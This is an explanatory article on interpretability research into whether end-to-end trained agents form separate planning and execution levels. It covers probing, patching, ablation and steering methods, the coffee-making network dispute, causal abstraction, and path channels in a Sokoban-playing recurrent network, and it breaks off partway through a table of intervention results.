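# Whether end-to-end trained agents contain separate planning and execution levels

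## What it would mean to find a planner and an executor inside one model

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in an observation, such as the text of a file or a picture of a screen, produces an action, and then takes in the result. Engineers build some agents with a planner, which plans several actions ahead, and an executor, which turns that plan into the next action. Other agents are a single neural network trained end to end, meaning that it learns to go from observations to actions without a separately built planner or executor. Researchers have begun to ask whether something like these two parts forms inside such a network anyway, and how anyone could tell.

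In an invented coding task, a user reports that a function for reading dates from text fails when a date includes a time zone. The first agent to work on it has two parts. One language model, the planner, writes a list of steps: reproduce the fault, find the function, change it, correct the other files that call it, and run the tests. A second language model, the executor, receives one step at a time and issues the commands to carry it out. Anyone can read the list to see what the agent is going to do, delete a step to see whether the agent skips it, or replace the planner and keep the executor.

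The other agent is a single model. Suppose it receives the same report and issues the same commands in the same order. It has no list to delete, so we can only look for a plan in the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the activity those weights produce while the model runs, and the text it writes. The commands alone are weak evidence of a plan, because a set of learned reactions could produce them too. The model might open a file because an error message names it, edit a line because it looks wrong, and run the tests because it has just made an edit. Each reaction depends only on the present situation, so a model made of such reactions would contain no plan, even though it would look organised from outside.

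### Levels of acting and levels of a network

The idea that acting has levels is older than these agents, and driving is a standard example. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021, since replaced by a 2026 edition) defines the grades of self-driving car from 0 to 5. It also divides driving into three kinds of effort, following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon on models of driver behaviour. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go, and by which route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding to overtake. Operational effort is making split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration.

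These control levels divide the work of acting by what is being decided and how far ahead. The scheme doesn't imply that separate machinery does each part, and the levels can overlap. SAE International lists watching the road as both tactical and operational, and it puts the planning of manoeuvres at the tactical level, so planning is not confined to the top. Fixing the date bug similarly involves deciding to repair the function rather than, say, reject dates with time zones; choosing the next file to open; and getting the characters of the edit right.

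In a neural network, "level" can also suggest depth, and the two meanings are easy to run together. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of network layers, each of which reads from the vector and adds to it. Someone who reports a "planning level" in such a model might have any of four things in mind:

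- a range of network layers, with planning in the middle of the stack, for example, and execution near the end;
- a set of units (single artificial neurons), or of directions, which are patterns of activity across many units at once;
- a stretch of time or of token positions, as when a model works out its course while processing the last words of the bug report and draws on the result afterwards;
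- a part of the written output, such as a paragraph headed "Plan" above the first command.

These can occur separately. A model might compute a plan early in the session, in a deep layer, along directions that overlap with everything else, and write none of it down. This unwritten planning is called latent planning. So finding that a fact about the future becomes readable at the twentieth layer shows where the fact appears in the computation, but not whether it serves planning or execution.

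### Two definitions of planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained by trial and error on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Earlier definitions of planning assumed that an agent consults an explicit world model, a component that predicts what each action would lead to. This network had no such component, so the paper defines plans as sequences of potential future actions and requires a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

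For the date bug, forming a plan would mean internal activity that represents something like "change the function, then the files that call it". Evaluation would mean that the model drops a possible change because of its consequences, for instance because adding a new argument to the function would break forty other files. Influence would mean that the next command depends on the plan and its evaluation. Evaluation is the hardest of these to establish. Bush and colleagues describe their evidence on how plans form and change as qualitative, and base their firmer claims on interventions.

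In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object to the habit in language model research of decoding a future word from a model's activity and calling the result planning. A model that can only count 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning, because its future tokens are easy to predict. Their own definition requires an internal representation of some token or concept *t* that has two effects. It must cause the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *n* is the length of the input and *k* is greater than 1, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to output a context that licenses *t*, which they call backward planning.

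Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an" rather than "a". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", activity that represents Austin may already be present at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the word "is" would be the same whatever the capital was. If so, the representation causes the later word without affecting the word before it, which is forward planning without backward planning.

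This definition is stricter about causes, because the goal has to shape the steps that lead to it. It is looser in other respects, because the model doesn't have to compare different courses of action, and a horizon (the distance ahead that a plan representation reaches) of two tokens is enough. A coding model could meet the definition by importing a software library because it is going to call that library a little further down, though few programmers would call that a plan for fixing a bug.

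Neither definition mentions an executor. One undivided process could satisfy every condition in both.

### Reading activity and changing it

Four methods supply most of the evidence. One of them only reads a network's activity and the other three change it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given property from a model's internal activity. In the coding case, they might record the activity at the end of the bug report and train a probe to predict which file the model will edit ten commands later. The first worry is that the probe might work out the answer itself instead of detecting a plan the model has already formed. If the report names the file, the probe could succeed just by picking up the name. Bush and colleagues guard against this by using very small probes (the smallest has 160 parameters) and comparing them with probes that see only the raw game board.

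The second worry is that a probe shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also stress this limit in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for a probe that reads truthfulness from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activity into simpler features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely each feature lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to it. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%.

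A probe's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that the model lacks one, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision model that counts objects. In its middle layers, activity at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count there. In its final layer, probes could easily read the count at those positions, but it had no influence on the answer.

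Activation patching replaces internal activity in one run with activity from another, to see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activity, then runs the Colosseum sentence, replacing one piece of its activity with the saved version. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that piece carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The parts identified depend heavily on the choice of sentences. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead identify the parts that track the language. No result can be assumed to hold for prompts unlike those tested.

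The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activity from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can easily give different results. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone won't restore the output, but if either is enough, breaking A alone won't change it. An unchanged output therefore doesn't rule out a role for the patched part, because the output might have changed if another part had been patched too. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, nevertheless takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere.

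That problem applies to planners and executors, which by definition would work together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study what experimenters miss when they patch one site at a time. They prove that, for idealised connections in which one site responds linearly to another, such experiments cannot detect some interactions. If the candidate explanations are cubic polynomials, the undetectable part takes up 30% of the dimensions of that space with two sites and 71.4% with five. In their tests on real models, the interactions were never completely undetectable, but in 171 of 185 runs the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when they patched both sites together. The missed interaction may be small in a given case, but an experimenter has to patch both sites to find that out. For one well-studied pair of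 components in the small language model GPT-2, changing the first altered the effect of the second by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

Ablation removes or zeroes part of a network's activity to see what is lost. Hanna and Ameisen zero the features that stand for "accountant" and check whether the model still writes "an". Zeroing disturbs everything that relied on the activity, and it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Backup components may also compensate for part of the loss and so hide it; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this compensation was about 70%. Tiwari and colleagues add two safeguards that any ablation of an agent should have: a comparison with an equal number of random features, and a check that the output is still well formed. The second is needed because a coding model that emits gibberish after an ablation has lost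 more than its planning.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The direction often comes from a probe, a practice that *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces through several earlier studies. Bush and colleagues use this method to make their network take a longer route than it otherwise would. Success shows that the direction can change behaviour, but the network may not normally use it to do so. Kadu and colleagues point to earlier work in which interventions along chosen directions acted through dormant pathways. Steering can also produce the goal without the preparation for it. When Hanna and Ameisen steer a model towards a planned word, it often writes the word but rarely the matching article.

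### Five questions, and the one about damage

With these methods, five questions are worth asking of every network in which somebody claims to have found planning.

1. Can a probe read the plan out of the model's activity?
2. Does the plan drive behaviour, so that changing it changes what the model does?
3. Does the plan last across steps, or does the model work it out afresh before each action?
4. Can researchers damage planning and spare execution, and also damage execution and spare planning?
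5. Does the result hold beyond one task?

Suppose the coding model does well on everything except the fourth. A probe predicts the later edits, altering the plan representation redirects the commands, the representation persists from the first command to the last, and all this holds in other projects and programming languages. That would be strong evidence of foresight, but it would still be compatible with a single process in which the same activity represents the later edits and produces the next command. The parts of the two-part agent can fail separately, and evidence of two control levels inside one model has to show that those levels can too.

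Neuroscientists call the required pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs function 1 and spares function 2, while damage to B does the reverse. Both halves are necessary because if an ablation ruins the coding model's planning but leaves its ability to write edits intact, planning may just be the harder task and the first to suffer from any damage. A second ablation, after which the model still opens the right files in the right order but makes faulty edits, would rule out that explanation.

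The executor depends on the planner's output, so damage to either will lower the share of bugs the model fixes. Planning and execution therefore need separate tests. An execution test could give the damaged model the next step in plain words ("rename this argument in this file") and check whether it complies. A planning test could check whether the model picks sensible files in a sensible order, regardless of whether the edits work. The dissociation alone doesn't show what the two functions are. A model might keep its knowledge of Python separate from its knowledge of file names, which would be a real division without a planner. Evidence that one of the two functions represents future actions has to come from the questions about reading and driving.

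Where to damage the model is also uncertain. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small networks on a set of laboratory tasks and tried to separate two of them, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, removing units chosen for their role in either task produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00). When they looked for directions instead of units, the score rose to 0.37 if the directions had to be at right angles and to 0.47 if they didn't. The two functions were separable, but not by selecting specialised units. So a failure to find planning units in a coding model would not show that its planning and execution are not separate.

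This result may not carry over to agents, for two reasons. First, Saha and colleagues report a similar separation of grammar from meaning in language models, but there they tested which sentences landed near each other in each set of directions, not whether one function survives when the other is damaged. Second, the two laboratory tasks share no computational requirements, which makes them about as easy to separate as two functions can be. A planner and an executor work on the same bug in the same files, and the executor is useless without the planner's output.

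## An early dispute: a network that makes coffee without a stored task hierarchy

Psychologists argued over a version of this question about twenty years ago, using the example of people making coffee. The task has levels, since lifting a spoon is part of adding sugar, which is part of making coffee. They disagreed over whether the system that controls the behaviour has the same levels.

Most earlier models assumed that a routine task such as making coffee requires a stored hierarchy. They built on a 1951 argument by the psychologist Karl Lashley that one action can't by itself determine the next, because the same action is followed by different ones in different routines. After stirring a cup, a person may drink from it or reach for the cream. Lashley concluded that something must represent the wider task, and he called it a schema. Later theorists arranged schemas in a hierarchy. In *Contention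 Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, Cooper and Shallice (2000) presented a working model of coffee-making with these levels built in by design. Its lowest units stand for single actions and its higher units for larger parts of the task, while "goal nodes" control whether activation passes from one level down to the next.

### One pool of fifty units

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, tried to produce the same behaviour without the levels. They used a recurrent network whose inputs describe the object it is looking at and the object it is holding. Its output is one of 19 actions, some of which move things (pour, stir, put down) while others only shift its gaze. The network has 50 hidden units between input and output. Each hidden unit also receives the previous activity of all 50, and this loop is the network's only memory. Each action updates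 a simple simulated kitchen, which then supplies the next input.

The network learned by predicting the next action in correct sequences. These covered four versions of the coffee task, with cream and sugar in either order and the sugar from a packet or a bowl, and two versions of a tea task. The coffee sequence that the paper prints in full has 37 steps. The training also included 267 single-step examples of what one can physically do with the objects. The sequences did not mark where a subtask began or ended. Botvinick and Plaut then let the trained network act on its own 300 times, and it made no errors. In 200 of these runs, an extra input specified the drink, but only at the first step. In the other 100, the network received no instruction and made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

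Adding sugar from a packet takes the same eleven actions whether the network is making tea or coffee. Afterwards, it is holding a spoon and looking at a cup of brown liquid. It should then put down the spoon and drink if it is making tea, but look for the cream carton if it is making coffee and hasn't yet added cream. The input is identical in both cases, so the difference in action has to come from the hidden units.

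Botvinick and Plaut treated each pattern of hidden activity as a point in a 50-dimensional space and plotted the network's path through the sugar subtask, reduced to two dimensions. The paths for tea and coffee had almost the same shape but were slightly offset. Botvinick and Plaut call this effect, in which the wider task slightly changes the representation of every step, shading. The network kept track of sugar in the same way. Sugar doesn't change how the cup looks, but the network's states while adding cream differed slightly depending on whether sugar had already gone in.

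They also tested whether the difference between the hidden activity patterns for tea and coffee affected the network's actions. They held the input fixed at the end of the sugar subtask and moved the hidden activity in small steps from its tea pattern towards its coffee pattern. The output for putting down the spoon weakened and the output for looking at the carton grew, until the carton output was stronger. So information about which drink is being made affects the next action, even though no unit in the network represents "make tea".

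One might prefer a network without a stored task hierarchy because similar routines are hard to divide into schemas. For example, a waiter may have three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two. A designer of schemas has to decide whether to give the waiter one sugar schema or several. A single schema doesn't account for the different amounts, while separate schemas don't capture how much the routines share. Botvinick and Plaut trained their network on the three orders, and it performed all of them correctly. Its internal paths overlapped where the routines did.

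### What noise did to the network

Botvinick and Plaut next added random noise to the hidden units after every action. With a little noise, most mistakes came at the point where one subtask ended and another began, and the network usually then performed a complete subtask in the wrong place. It added sugar twice, left the sugar out, or put cream in the tea. Distracted people make the same kinds of slip. Like people, the network also tended to lapse from a rarer routine into a more common one. The odds of cream in the tea were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common.

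The distances between hidden states explain this. At the end of the cream subtask, the state for "sugar already added" is close to the state for "no sugar yet", so a small disturbance can turn one into the other, and the two require different actions. In the middle of the subtask, the two states are even closer together, but the next action is the same either way, so a mix-up has no visible effect until the subtask ends. Botvinick and Plaut therefore predicted that people would make more errors at the next transition if they were interrupted halfway through a subtask than if they were interrupted just before the transition. In *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task*, Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) had volunteers make coffee repeatedly while coping with interruptions, and the prediction held.

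The low-noise results also show that a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, can suggest two control levels in a network built without them. Low noise disrupts the order of the subtasks but leaves the steps inside each one intact, as if it had damaged a planner and spared an executor. But the noise was always applied to the same fifty units, and larger amounts broke up the subtasks as well. Botvinick and Plaut trace both kinds of error to a single cause. In their account, the choice between subtasks fails first because the states it depends on are the hardest to tell apart.

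The network reproduces routines, but it doesn't plan, at least in Bush and colleagues' sense, because it never evaluates a course of action by its consequences. Botvinick and Plaut limit their claim accordingly. They accept that people sometimes represent goals explicitly, and they expect a model of planning to need an extra component that forecasts the results of actions.

### What each side counts as a hierarchy

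Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, rejected even the limited claim. They understood Botvinick and Plaut to treat schemas and goals as epiphenomenal in routine behaviour, meaning that an observer can describe the behaviour in those terms but they do not help produce it. Cooper and Shallice used further arguments and simulations to point out theoretical and empirical difficulties for the recurrent network, and concluded that explicit schemas and goals, organised in a hierarchy and with causal effects on behaviour, are needed.

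In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied that their critics, Cooper and Shallice, had mistaken superficial details of implementation for basic theory. They also argued that the critics had underestimated what recurrent networks can compute and had in some ways misdescribed how the two accounts were related. Cooper and Shallice did not concede, and responded with *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed* (2006).

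Each side had a valid criticism of the other's model. Cooper and Shallice's 2000 model had a built-in hierarchy, so it didn't explain how people acquire one. It also failed to reproduce a pattern in patients whose brain damage disrupts everyday tasks, where those who make more errors leave out proportionally more steps. The recurrent network learned its routines and reproduced that pattern under heavy noise. But it learned only a few fixed routines for two drinks, which provides little evidence about behaviour that has to adapt to new goals. *The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) later presented a hierarchical model that covers both the acquisition and control of routines, and in which the need for control from above appears to shrink with practice.

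The dispute is partly about what "hierarchy" means. Cooper and Shallice mean a control system in which each schema or goal has its own representation and the higher ones act on the lower ones. Botvinick and Plaut see hierarchy as a property of the task, which a network can follow without being hierarchical itself. Their network carried information about the drink, the subtask and the step, but superimposed all of it on the same units, so they write that "the system itself contains no schemas at all".

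"Epiphenomenal" seems the wrong word for this arrangement, because shifting the hidden activity from tea towards coffee changed the action. The network has task-level information with causal effects, but no unit or group of units is reserved for that information.

Botvinick and Plaut's plots and distances don't settle whether the levels are separable, though. Functions that share units can still occupy separate directions, as they did in the networks of Saha and colleagues. A path that keeps its shape but shifts sideways is roughly what one would see if one direction encoded the drink and others encoded the step. But the states for sweetened and unsweetened coffee drew together in the middle of the cream subtask and moved apart again towards its end, so at least that part of the context was not a constant offset.

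### A robot with fast and slow units

A robot study from the same decade falls between the two positions. Yamashita and Tani (2008), in *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, controlled a humanoid robot with a recurrent network that had two groups of units. Activity could change quickly from one step to the next in the fast units, but only gradually in the slow units. After training, the fast units generated reusable movements and the slow units sequenced them.

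This division of labour closely resembles the one Cooper and Shallice describe, and it arose in the kind of network that Botvinick and Plaut favour. But the designers imposed the two speeds. Units that can only change gradually are poor at controlling quick movements, so training can more easily use them to hold something steady across several movements. The study shows that training can turn a difference in speed into a difference in function, but not that it would produce the same division in a network whose units all run at one speed.

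Someone who only watched a drink being made could not tell whether a hierarchy of schemas or a single pool of fifty units was making it. Behaviour organised in levels therefore doesn't show that the mechanism has levels. Researchers can also look inside the network, but what they find depends on how freely they can match its activity to the parts of an algorithm.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

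*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) puts this problem in mathematical form. It examines causal abstraction, a standard for deciding whether a network implements a given algorithm. The standard requires that changing a variable in the algorithm have the same effect on the output as changing the matching activity in the network.

One of their tests uses sentences in which two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and then Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name. If an experimenter replaces this variable's value with the value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm answers "Kristi". The experimenter then patches a language model with the matching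 piece of its activity from that other sentence and checks whether it also switches to "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

The experimenter needs a map to find "the matching piece". The map converts the model's activity into new coordinates, assigns some of them to the variable, and converts everything back after the swap. The simplest map leaves the activity as it is and picks out individual units. A linear map can pick out directions. A non-linear map, in these experiments a small reversible neural network, can transform the space in more complicated ways.

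Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map may be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The proof needs some further conditions, which they consider reasonable:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no network layer loses any information about the input;
- some pattern of activity at each network layer can produce each possible output;
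- the order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's computation.

The second and third conditions explain why the result is possible. If the activity still contains the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can do the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. It can recover the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and choose a replacement pattern that leads to the required answer.

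If the result carries over to recurrent networks, unrestricted matching could not settle the coffee dispute. A hierarchy of schemas and a flat alternative are both algorithms for making the same drinks, so an experimenter could find either one in the same fifty units. For the same reason, unrestricted matching could not show whether a coding model has a separate planner and executor.

In the experiments, the maps could supply abilities that the networks didn't have. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps gave a perfect match to the names algorithm in models of every size, even when the weights were still random. The largest model began to master the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training they examined. Linear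 maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But in a separate task about comparing inputs, one of the three algorithms never matched much more than half the time, probably because even the non-linear map was too small for it.

Saying that a network implements an algorithm becomes informative again when the map between the two is restricted. The usual restriction is to linear maps, which would mean looking for the planner and executor as directions in the network's activation space. But this assumes that the network encodes the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, but it does mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are plainly non-linear. The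 coffee network is also a small recurrent network, so failing to find linear directions in it would be only weak evidence against a separate planner and executor. Even a linear map may learn part of the task itself, since Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that linear maps agreed with the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right.

A second restriction is that the map must work on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. It had apparently memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for all of them. For a coding model, the equivalent would be to fit the map on some software projects and test it on others. Sutter and colleagues' random models suggest another check, which is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If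 a planner and an executor appear there too, they come from the map rather than the network.

Researchers can also report how the match improves as the map grows more complex, instead of choosing one level of complexity. A match achieved with a simple map is more convincing than one that needs eight layers of extra computation. However, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. They recommend judging case by case and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding.

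## The Sokoban network: plans stored in some channels, the next move in others

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box moves it one square forward if that square is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. This makes the game a common test of planning. Most levels in the studies below have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight grid.

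In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Sokoban to see whether it would learn to plan without having planning built in. They called the design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version that later researchers analyzed has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. Every layer has a memory in the shape of the board, with 32 numbers for each square, and carries it over to the next tick and the next move. A final stage turns the last layer's memory into a choice of move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

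The network learned by trial and error, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level. It has no explicit world model, but it solved 99% of unseen test levels. Three other designs with some planning procedure built into their architecture solved 84%, 57% and 56%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly few examples, and do better with more time to think, and the DRC did all three. For instance, it solved more levels when they made it wait a few steps before its first move. But a large stock of learned reactions might produce the same behaviour, so the next step was to look inside the network.

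### Arrows on squares

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC of the same size and guessed how it might represent a plan. What happens on a Sokoban square depends mostly on its neighbours, so they looked for information about single squares and settled on two concepts. The first is whether the player will step onto the square again in this level and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether the player will push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never.

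The smallest probe uses only the 32 numbers that one network layer keeps for one square. Its accuracy is measured by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect probe. For upward pushes, the probe scored 0.80, 0.91 and 0.88 at the three network layers. A comparison probe given only the contents of the square scored zero. When both kinds of probe also covered the eight neighbouring squares, the comparison probe's score rose to 0.40, while the probes on the network's activity scored above 0.9.

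The plan was about equally readable at all three network layers, so there was no sign of a split between planning in the early layers and execution in the late ones. In deeper networks, box pushes tended to be readable at earlier layers than the player's own steps. In a DRC with nine network layers and one tick per move, the probes could reliably read box pushes at the sixth to eighth layers and the player's steps at the eighth and ninth. In a network of 24 blocks with no memory, the probes for box pushes were best at about the tenth block and those for the player's steps at about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that these networks first work out where the boxes should go and then what that means for the player. Both concern moves that may be far in the future, so this is an order between two parts of a plan rather than between planning and execution. The smaller DRC reuses its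 three network layers at every tick, which might hide a similar order.

The plan seems to be a map with arrows on it, which shows what will happen on each square but not when. If the plan were a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right", a probe should be able to read off the move that the network will make in five steps' time. Bush and colleagues trained much larger probes to do this, with access to a whole network layer, but these probes did only slightly better than ones that saw the raw board. Because the map doesn't show when each move will happen, some further process has to turn it into a next move.

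A bad guess about the form of the plan can sink the whole investigation. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave several AI research systems a trained Sokoban network and the question of whether it planned, without access to the web. Their own system rediscovered 75.8% of the findings they had extracted from Bush and colleagues' paper. The others managed between 6.1% and 19.2%, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on. (The models may have met the published paper in training, so this is weak evidence as a replication.)

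### Changing the route

If the arrows belong to a plan, they should improve with extra computation. Bush and colleagues made their network stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows increasingly matched what the network later did. They also built levels in which an obvious first push would block a corridor with another box at its far end. With a corridor of two squares, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time. With a corridor of 14 squares, it needed three extra steps to solve at least half. This would be expected if the plan has to extend back along the corridor before the network can rule out the obvious push.

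To test whether the arrows drive behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network takes without intervention, and a long one. They used the directions found by their probes to write "never" onto the squares of the short route and an arrow onto the first square of the long one. They counted how often the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with directions from untrained, random probes.

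| Network layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Last | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes outperformed the random ones in every case, but the averages don't show how much the random probes' success rates varied. For the player's route at the last network layer, the standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked quite well.

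Results from another set of levels suggest that the network's layers use the plan in somewhat different ways, although they all contain it. In these levels, the network always made the tempting push and failed unless it had time to think. A single arrow could replace the thinking time. At the second layer, an arrow pointing the player into the corridor worked well, while an arrow pointing the box aside did no better than a random one. At the last layer, the box arrow was much more effective than the player arrow. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan at the second layer or just after.

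Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder version of the test, on difficult levels not designed for it. Changing a box arrow redirected the box in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted it a success if any worked without getting the box stuck. If they stopped intervening partway through a bad plan, the network usually made a better one and followed it.

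They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles before a push it can't undo. The decoded plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and they conclude that the network uses the circles as time to plan. This suggests that the executor doesn't simply carry out what a planner has settled, because the next move can depend on whether the plan is ready.

### From probes to channels

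A probe combines all 32 numbers for a square, so it doesn't show which of them matter. A channel is one of those numbers taken across every square, forming a grid the size of the board. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand, 32 in each of three network layers.

Most channels have a readable meaning. In a box-right channel, for example, a square is active if the player is going to push a box rightwards off that square. Other channels do the same for the player's own steps, or combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 channels path channels. Another eight contain only the next move, eight mostly mark target positions, and 21 have no clear meaning.

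The path channels also differ in how far ahead they predict. Short-term channels predict movements up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict movements from there to about 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times in different directions, and a single arrow can't represent both pushes. A long-term channel stores the later push while the earlier push suppresses the matching short-term channel. Once the player has made the earlier push, the suppression ends and the later push's arrow moves to the short-term channel.

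The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new activity from the square and its neighbours. Some kernels react to the picture of the board and start arrows next to boxes, targets and the player. Others extend a chain of arrows by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so chains tend to turn only when necessary. Walls produce negative activity, which stops a chain and can travel back along it, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace it. When two short-term arrows compete for one square, they suppress each other and the stronger one wins.

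The paper tests some of these steps by breaking them. In one level, a chain growing back from the target ran into a wall, shrank, and then found the right way. Forcing the negative activity at the wall to be positive kept the chain from shrinking, and the plan went straight through the wall. In a similar test on 512 levels, forcing the activity positive prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The paper attributes the lower figure to the other roles of negative activity in short-term channels, such as in the competition between arrows. In another level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels that connect box-down and box-right left both routes active, and the network never settled on one.

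### A small board worked by hand

On the board below, P is the player, B the box, T the target and # a wall. Walls also surround the whole board.

```
     a  b  c  d
1    P  .  .  .
2    .  B  .  .
3    #  #  #  T
```

The box has to go right twice and then down once. The player has to stand to its left to push it right and above it to push it down, so the solution takes six moves: down, right, right, up, right, down. The following account of how the network would find this solution is idealised, with one sheet per direction and only the chains that survive.

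The picture of the box starts an arrow pointing right at b2. The picture of the target starts an arrow pointing down at d2, because a push from there would land the box on T. The arrow at b2 then extends forwards to c2. The arrow at d2 extends backwards around a corner and meets it there, because a box pushed right from c2 would arrive at d2. An arrow pointing down at b2 would lead into the wall at b3, so negative activity removes it. An arrow pointing right at d2 would lead into the outer wall, so it loses to the arrow pointing down.

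Next, the player's channels copy the box arrows, shifted by one square to where the player has to stand. "Push right from b2" becomes "step right from a2", and "push down from d2" becomes "step down from d1". The pushes account for three of the six moves. The other three are walking, and the player's channels find them by extending their own chains, which gives the network one map for the box and another for the player.

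```
     Box                  Player
     a  b  c  d           a  b  c  d
1    .  .  .  .      1    ↓  .  →  ↓
2    .  →  →  ↓      2    →  →  ↑  .
3    #  #  #  T      3    #  #  #  T
```

Neither map contains the order of the moves. The next-action channels recover it by looking up the arrow under the player. Four of them, one for each direction, respond at the player's square. A signal marking that square raises all four, and the arrow there in the player's map lowers the three for the other directions. The arrow at a1 points down, so when the player is at a1, only the "down" channel stays high. Four more channels spread the winning direction over the whole sheet, and the final stage of the network reads it and moves the player down. The new picture, with the player at a2, cancels the arrow at a1, and the arrow under the player now points right.

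The Sokoban network comes closer to the planner and executor of the introduction than the coffee-making network, in which the same fifty units carried information about both the drink and the step. Here the plan and the next move are mostly in different channels, with different horizons. The next-action channels predict the next move almost perfectly but do not predict later moves. Depth plays some part, because all eight next-action channels are in the last layer. But that layer also contains 20 path channels, so cutting the network between two layers would not separate the plan from the next move.

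### Half of a double dissociation

Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activity of each group of channels to try to make the network take a different action from the one it was about to take. The table shows how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| Channels changed | Number of channels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the whole board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the player's square | 4 | 98.9% |
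| Box and player movement together | 30 | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 20 | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 10 | 53.2% |

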